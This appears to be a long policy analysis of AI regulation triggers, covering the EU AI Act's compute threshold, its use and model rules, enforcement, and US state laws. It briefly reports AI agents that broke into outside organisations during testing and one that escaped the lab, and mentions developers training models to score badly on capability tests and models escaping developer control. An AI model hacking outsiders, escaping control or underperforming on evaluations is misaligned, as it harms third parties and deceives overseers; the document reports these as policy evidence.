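If lawmakers want a training compute threshold to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, they should lower it over time, because reaching that ability takes less and less compute. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise instead, because the compute used to train them keeps growing. If that compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at 10^25 operations in 2023 would have to be about 1.3 × 10^27 in 2026 to keep pace.

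The AI Act seems to aim at the most advanced models, since its extra duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed theirs. The European Commission expects that level of capability to change over time, but the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations stays the same until somebody changes it.

As a result, more and more models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's count of 33 dates from mid-2025 and must now be too low. The count was uncertain even then, because Epoch rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision and could not rule out another 22 models. Six of the 33 had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could mean they were actually below the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

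Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU unit evaluating these models had 36 staff in July 2026. If it stayed that size, there would be about three to eight models per person by the end of 2028, though older models may need little attention.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the lower threshold includes many older models that probably don't pose a systemic risk. The study was independent advice, and the Commission didn't adopt it as its own position.

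Epoch's list gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of these are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch gave no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a threshold of 10^26 could have covered fewer than ten models in mid-2025 and might have missed some of the best.

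Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 the largest run on Epoch's list was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates were above that. But developers couldn't be sure which rules would apply to a model they were still planning, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run.

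*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch estimates that two models from the French developer Mistral took 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that their model is risky. Developers could then present evidence about the model itself, which would matter most for models that the compute threshold misclassifies.

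The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The Commission planned to brief EU governments in September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly because preparations for the rules on high-risk systems were late. The National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned.

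The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure by early December 2026. Even raising it to 10^26 might not reduce the number of covered models for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the central projection is right, a threshold of 10^26 would cover more models at the start of 2027 than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on.

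## Judging the EU AI Act's use rules and model rules

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold because it had no rules for general-purpose models. It covered only AI systems and sorted them by intended use. It would have banned a few practices and put safety duties on a list of high-risk uses. For limited-risk uses, it would have required little more than transparency, such as telling people they were talking to a machine. The European Parliament's research service traces the chapter on models to later changes by the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments.

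### How the model chapter got in

A law based on intended purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. Suppose a developer offers a language model for any lawful use, and a software firm builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the software firm would have had nearly all the duties, although only the developer knew what was in the training data.

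The Council had begun to deal with this problem before ChatGPT's release. It agreed its position six days after the release, on 6 December 2022, so most of the drafting came earlier. Its text would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and the Commission would have settled the details later. A provider could have avoided these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith.

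The Parliament went further in June 2023. Its position covered all "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, test and document their models, and enter them in an EU database, however customers used them.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology, so the law should regulate applications. They proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two of the best-known European developers, made the same argument. The Commission proposed a compromise that month, with light duties for every general-purpose model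 and heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

Researchers were also divided. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that rules should apply to specific high-risk applications, because no developer can assess every use that customers might find for a model. More than 50 researchers and organisations took the opposite view, signing a brief from the AI Now Institute, a US research group. They argued that some harms start with choices in development, such as which data to train on, and that a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. More than 150 executives, from companies including Renault and Heineken, complained that the Parliament's draft would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use.

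Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept the use rules and added a chapter close to the Commission's compromise. The three governments' claim about where risk lies is essentially that use context predicts harm. This has held up fairly well for accidents, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

### How the use rules work

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. One covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside safety check before sale. Many medical devices fall under this route. The other covers the uses in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only the uses named within each area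 count. In employment, they include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and deciding on promotions or dismissals.

A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A program that copies dates from CVs into a table would probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their performance at work.

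The provider decides whether the exemption applies. In September 2023, more than 100 civil society groups asked legislators to remove it because companies would be judging their own products. The final law partly meets this objection by requiring the provider to document its assessment, show it to regulators on request, and register the system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the registration requirement but cut some of the information that providers must enter.

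The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep records, write instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it appropriately accurate. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs.

Article 6 uses context in a limited way. Its exemption depends on whether a system's output materially influences a decision, and the evidence suggests that this matters. But the provider makes this assessment before anyone has installed the system, based on its intended use. The deployer's duties reflect actual use more closely because they apply to the institution where the mistakes happen.

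### How the model rules work

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free, open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

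Under Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has high impact capabilities.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The model keeps its classification unless the provider persuades the Commission.

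The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, input and output types, benchmark results and market reach. Designation is the only way the law could reach a highly capable distilled model trained with a quarter of the threshold compute. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

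Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

### The complaint about technological neutrality

Technological neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate a technology's effects on people without favouring one technical design over another. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the Act followed this principle at first, with a definition of AI systems based on context, but departed from it when lawmakers added compute thresholds. They doubt that a single number can measure a model's risk well, and argue that techniques such as distillation may soon make compute a poor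 measure.

Meyers and colleagues also think the law assumes too simple a chain, from model provider to system provider to deployer. Companies now combine several models in one product, and cloud platforms offer large numbers of models but have little role in the Act. Agents are a particular difficulty because they move between tasks and settings, so they don't fit neatly under either the use rules or the model rules. Much of their risk also depends on how the deployer sets them up.

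The complaint about agents seems stronger than the complaint about compute. Article 51 makes capability the legal test, and the Act lets providers contest the presumption based on training compute and lets the Commission change the threshold, so the law is more flexible than a fixed compute cutoff. It will still work like one if the Commission seldom designates models below 10^25 floating-point operations and providers seldom contest the presumption.

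Annex III also builds in assumptions about future risk, since it fixes a list of uses that lawmakers considered risky at the time. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to models through cloud platforms, supported the CERRE project, although the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

### One model in a hiring tool

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. An independent software firm builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retail chain uses the tool. Three organisations then have duties:

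| Organisation | Role under the Act | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Document the model, inform the software firm, test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data for bias, write instructions, build in human oversight, register the tool, monitor it after sale | December 2027 |
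| Retail chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the tool, keep logs, tell applicants and staff representatives about it | December 2027 |

Suppose the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The developer's systemic risk tests probably won't reveal this, because they are designed to detect large-scale dangers and the developer may never see the retailer's applicants. The software firm has to look for the bias, but its cause may be in training data that the firm can't inspect.

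Article 25 is meant to close this gap. It requires the software firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the firm needs to comply. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the supplies that Article 25 covers and made breaches of it punishable by fines. The article exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

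If there is no software firm, the duties move to the retailer. When its personnel department starts ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot, the retailer has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker then has to hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

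That exception resembles the escape clause in the Council's 2022 position, and the AI Now signatories had objected to this kind of disclaimer. A sentence in the terms of use can leave a retailer with all the provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. A retailer that knows the law would stop using the chatbot this way, which may be what the legislators wanted, but many small employers probably won't know the law.

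The type of employer also matters. A city council that used the same tool would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, while a private retailer usually wouldn't. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for these assessments.

Who supervises the hiring tool depends on who built it. If an independent software firm built it, national authorities supervise the firm and the Commission's AI Office supervises the model. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both. The AI Office would then find it easier to compare one model across several products, but only products made by the model's developer.

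### Reporting serious incidents

The Act's use rules and model rules use the same definition of a serious incident, but the reports come from different companies, go to different authorities and started at different times.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider; a deployer that finds an incident must tell the provider and then the authorities | The model's provider |
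| Who receives the report | The authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights | "Without undue delay" |
| In practice from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

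The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for model providers to report serious incidents, which the AI Act requires them to do "without undue delay". The deadlines are similar to those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model.

Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so in practice nobody has to report under it.

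Meyers and colleagues point out a gap between the Act's use rules and its model rules. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to report serious incidents, and the Act doesn't require them and the companies that build on their models to share incident information with each other. If a small model caused bias in one hiring tool, the toolmaker would have to tell the authorities, but the model's developer might never find out. The same fault could then continue in ten other products, and the reports might look like unrelated failures by different toolmakers.

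For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires reports of injuries. A missed cancer would be recorded in the device system and not under the AI Act. Anyone comparing AI harms across sectors would therefore have to combine the two sets of records, and might face the same matching and coding problems that US researchers have had with device reports.

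### Enforcement of the model rules

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

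The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a provider ignores a request, it can expect a second request and then a fine.

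The first serious test concerns events that happened before any deployment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. One case is the Hugging Face break-in, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office considered insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

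Lawyers told Constantin that the Act may not reach these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial set up outside the laboratory to collect data, which poorly describes an agent that got out by accident. If the lawyers are right, the model rules wouldn't cover some of the cases that best support having them. A capability rule that starts only at release can't deal with harm during testing.

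It also isn't clear how well incident reporting worked. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. But according to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

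The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The version of this regulation in the EU's Official Journal is dated 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's research service says the EU adopted it on 29 May, but that can't be right, because the signed text records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

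According to the regulation's recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have raised the cost of compliance too much to justify the original date. The record supports this. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply, so standards matter a lot to small firms. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the high-risk standards had appeared by October 2026. Governments were late as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission about their single contact point for supervision.

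Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model rules don't have any either. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested them and was pointing providers to the Code of Practice instead. It could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, but that would have been harder because the high-risk rules apply to a huge number of providers and deployers under 27 sets of authorities, while the model rules apply to a fairly small group of developers under one regulator. The regulators seem to have started with the rules that were easier to administer.

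The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A firm that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without complying, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption gives firms a reason to avoid major updates, which could reduce safety if newer versions are more accurate, as they were for the sepsis alert.

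### The new bans

One use rule moved faster, and since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recitals refer to the spread of "nudification" apps, and the Grok images had shown how quickly such pictures could multiply on a large platform.

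Under the ban, a provider can't sell a system made for this purpose. It also can't sell a general image tool that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material without major technical changes, unless it has taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. The text lists the system's training and capabilities among the factors that can make such use foreseeable. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

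This combines the two approaches sensibly. The rule applies based on a system's capability, and a company's compliance depends on its safeguards. The ban doesn't depend on training compute, so it can reach a small image generator that the model rules would not cover. According to the recitals, developing image-making abilities is not in itself banned.

The ban also addresses the problem of unknown consent, which led Narayanan and Kapoor to withdraw their example. A provider of a system intended for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Everyone else must prevent the images.

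The ban's narrow definition leaves some harm uncovered. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible, so the ban would probably not cover Grok's pictures of women in bikinis, however humiliating they were for the women.

### Whether the evidence favours the delayed half

For medical AI, the evidence favours the use rules, which the EU delayed. The sepsis program's accuracy varied between departments of the same hospitals, and a larger share of reported use problems than of reported device problems led to harm. The duties that would help most, such as monitoring a system where it is in use, won't apply to these products until August 2028. Until then, patients have some protection from existing device law, which requires manufacturers to check their products before sale and report injuries.

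The evidence is weaker for Annex III. Hiring, credit and welfare decisions have no records comparable to the FDA's. MIT's tracker puts 26% of incidents in the Act's high-risk category, but we can't calculate a rate of harm from that figure without knowing what share of AI use falls in the same category.

Annex III also misses many cases where the setting clearly mattered. It probably wouldn't cover the Baltimore weapons detector, because its education entries are for uses such as admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams. Companion chatbots aren't listed, and driverless cars fall mostly under separate vehicle law. Much of the recorded harm would therefore have fallen outside the high-risk rules even if they had been enforced on time. Evidence that context matters doesn't necessarily show that this list is a good one, but it gives more support to the deployer duties. A school that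 had to assign a competent person to check the detector's alerts might have prevented the armed response, though that duty applies only to systems on the list.

The case for starting the model rules first depends on severity. Few recorded injuries can be traced to the capability of a frontier model, but this summer's break-ins show that capable agents can harm outsiders before release, and no hospital or employer could have prevented that. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians call for full enforcement for this reason. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check claims about compute and test results. Delaying the model rules to wait for better evidence of harm would have been a mistake, because that evidence might have come from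 a disaster.

The order of enforcement will also affect what researchers can learn. Until December 2027, the Act requires serious-incident reports only from providers of the most capable models. An analyst reading those reports in 2027 would find many incidents linked to capable models and almost none linked to hiring tools or exam software. That difference would result from the law's timetable and would not be evidence of which factor predicts harm.

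## Choosing what should trigger a rule

The EU's rules start from a list of uses and an amount of training compute, but a law could instead start from a model's test scores, the number of people who use it, the size of its developer or the incidents people report.

Lawmakers can choose a trigger more easily once they have settled which harm they want to prevent and who could prevent it. With the sepsis alert, the harm is that staff miss a patient's infection. The hospital can adjust the cut-off and decide who responds, and Epic can improve the program. Both know about an installation before the program scores its first patient, so installation makes a good trigger. A model that can break into other companies' systems needs an earlier trigger, because the harm may happen during testing, when only the developer can stop it.

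*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report after vetoing a strict bill on frontier models in 2024. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends designing them around a clearly stated goal. It also recommends that lawmakers be able to change both a threshold's value and its metric, for example by counting users instead of compute.

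| Trigger | When an official could know it |
|---|---|
| Developer's size or spending | Every year, before the developer trains a model |
| Training compute | As an estimate before training, and exactly afterwards |
| Category of use | When a provider states a purpose or a deployer changes it |
| Benchmark index | After training, usually before release |
| Reach | After release, once people are using the model |
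| Reported incidents | After the first harm or near miss |

### Training compute

Regulators can find out early how much compute a model uses, and according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), they could also use it to predict roughly what a new model would be able to do. That advantage shrinks as developers get more of their gains from other methods.

The typical model that a compute threshold misses is small but has strong skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A company can also run dozens of such models together on one task, but the threshold applies to each model separately. The typical false alarm is an old model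 that other developers have since overtaken.

A developer can avoid triggering the rule by stopping just below the threshold or by interpreting the counting rules in its own favor. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a run crashes and restarts, and what should happen if a model keeps learning after release. If two jurisdictions answer differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

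### A capability index

The AI Act's legal test for systemic risk is capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) shows how a regulator could measure it. The study, done for the Joint Research Centre, scored 33 models on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert half an hour), MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

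They combined the scores using principal component analysis. This method first puts the tests on a common scale, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Here that sum captured 69% of the variation. In terms of the raw scores, each a fraction from 0 to 1, the rounded formula is:

index = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

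Scores of 0.739, 0.596, 0.880 and 0.939 give o1-mini an index of about 2.5. A regulator would pick a reference model and cover every model that did at least as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an index of 0.99, as an arbitrary illustration.

The index and a compute threshold each catch models that the other misses. The index ranked o1-mini third, so it would catch that model, which a threshold of 10^26 operations almost certainly misses. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, below the index's cut-off, although its training compute was about four times the EU's threshold.

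The ranking was fairly stable when the researchers dropped any one of the four tests, with about 96% of pairs of models staying in the same order. The choice of reference model matters much more. Nine of the 33 models qualify when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do when it is o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st because it kept running out of its allowed output before submitting an answer, which shows how fragile the testing can be. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their example as a proof of concept with known faults, but this fault would be serious under their plan to save money by testing in stages. They suggest starting with MMLU-Pro and excusing any model that scores below 65%. R1 scored 50%, so its testing would have ended there. Alibaba's QwQ, another reasoning model, came 32nd, scoring almost zero on three tests and 81%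 on the fourth, which looks like a similar problem.

A developer could also cheat by training its model to do badly on the test or by testing it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose banning training on the test questions, keeping some questions secret, and using the regulator's own result when it is much higher than the developer's. They also point out that a low score makes a product look bad to customers. This deterrent is weak for a model used only inside the company.

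A general index may also miss a specific danger. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that one to three underlying abilities can't represent models' uneven skills, and that such measures poorly predict performance on new tests or in real use. A model could have a middling index score and still be very good at finding software flaws. The tests also become too easy, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating them and the cut-offs every six months.

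### Reach

According to the AI Act's recitals, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but this is only one factor the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. They propose that companies offering a model through an app or website report each month how many registered users sent it more than a set number of requests. For visitors without accounts, companies would count internet addresses. Companies that sell access to a model for use in other software would count their customers' accounts.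 The regulator would add up each model's figures across all companies, and reach would count towards systemic risk only if it was in the millions of users.

Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question does little to any one user, but the effect could add up across millions of people. The model doesn't have to be very capable to do this, so a trigger based on reach can cover models that the compute and benchmark triggers miss. Röttger and colleagues say such risks are almost certainly materialising now, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the covert-persuasion experiment, eight weeks of deliberate argument moved support for a policy by about one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. But one point among ten million users would be 100,000 people, and real use lasts longer than eight weeks.

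Reach misses people who never use the model themselves. The sepsis alert scored every patient in hundreds of hospitals, but the patients wouldn't count. Röttger and colleagues exclude such indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would count, and they leave critical settings such as healthcare out of their scope. Unless businesses report their own users, the measure can also undercount, since one business account may serve thousands of people. A company might stay below the trigger by spreading its users over several versions of a model, so the regulator would need a rule for when versions count as one. The typical false alarm is a popular model used only for harmless tasks such as writing emails.

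Monthly user counts would be useful even if no law used them as a trigger, because most AI incident data lack the number of users needed to calculate incident rates.

### Category of use

A rule triggered by use misses uses that nobody listed, and a provider can try to avoid it by describing its product narrowly or by forbidding risky uses in the terms of service.

Broad wording causes false alarms. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have covered AI that had a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so wide that an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. Texas lawmakers had stopped actively considering the bill by mid-March 2025. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks is one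 way to avoid this problem.

### The developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models or uses. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier systems. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.)

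A law triggered by a company's budget would need fewer updates, because budgets change more slowly than models. It could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model. For example, a spy might steal the method for training a powerful model. A company might also have one agent that can act on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the combination might be. The law could have each company disclose major new abilities at regular intervals, which would avoid having to decide what counts as a "new model".

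A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such attempts would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. They are less confident about small developers, because a spending trigger would miss dangerous abilities that spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this. The trigger also doesn't help with narrow products such as medical software, which they leave to other rules.

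According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the US executive branch is considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

### Reported incidents

Incident reports come too late for the first victim but can prevent later harm, and a near miss may be reported before anyone is hurt. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving after events that, according to the company, injured nobody. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers over AI.

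The sinus navigation device shows how a numerical trigger might work. Before the AI update, the FDA received about 2.7 reports a year. A rule could have required a review whenever eight reports arrived within 12 months. At the old rate, chance alone would produce that many in less than 1% of years. At the later average of 25 a year, eight reports would arrive in about four months. Growing sales could also push reports past the threshold, so reaching it would be a reason to investigate, not a finding that the AI was at fault.

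A company can weaken this trigger by blaming users or not investigating. The trigger also misses harm that people don't recognise as AI-related, and heavy press coverage of a product can cause false alarms.

### How California and New York combine triggers

Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, combine compute, company size and incidents as triggers. New York rewrote its act in March 2026 to match much of SB 53, according to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

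| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same |
| Extra duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk |
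| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Every developer of a covered model must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of the models. That duty applies even before a model is released, when the AI Act may not apply.

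New York's registration portal opened on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the new oversight office had its first full-time employee.

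Outsiders can't easily tell who is covered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report, counted three models above 10^26 among Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. The true number is almost certainly higher, since Epoch has no figures for several leading models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will register too. New York must publish a list of the developers that file, which should settle part of the question.

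The laws target very large harms. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the New York statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports, so researchers may learn little from them.

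New York originally covered models distilled from a frontier model, whatever their own training compute, but the rewrite removed that clause. CSIS suggests that lawmakers saw that other techniques might also produce small, powerful models. That would be a reason to broaden the clause, since removing it leaves out distilled models too. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct a federal standards body to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, because legal definitions may otherwise diverge.

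Illinois has passed a similar law, which starts in 2027 and adds a mandatory independent assessment. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states could in practice set a national standard. Congress could still override their laws, and in June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill that would do so for three years.

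### Five cases against six triggers

The next table shows whether each trigger would have applied before the harm if it had been in force. The thresholds are the EU's 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, GPT-4o's index score, several million users a month and spending of $1 billion a year. The use column is based on medical device law and the AI Act's current lists and bans. The incident column depends on whether an authority would have received an earlier warning.

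| Case | Compute | Index | Reach | Use | Spending | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus navigation device | No | No | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Sepsis alert | No | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Companion chatbot | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful |
| Fake-nude app | No | No | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| AI-found software flaws | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |

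Counting reports about the sinus device could have raised an alarm before some of the injuries, but nobody outside the FDA and the companies knows how the reports were spread over time. A trigger based on use might not cover the sepsis alert, because the program only advises clinicians and some device rules exempt advisory software.

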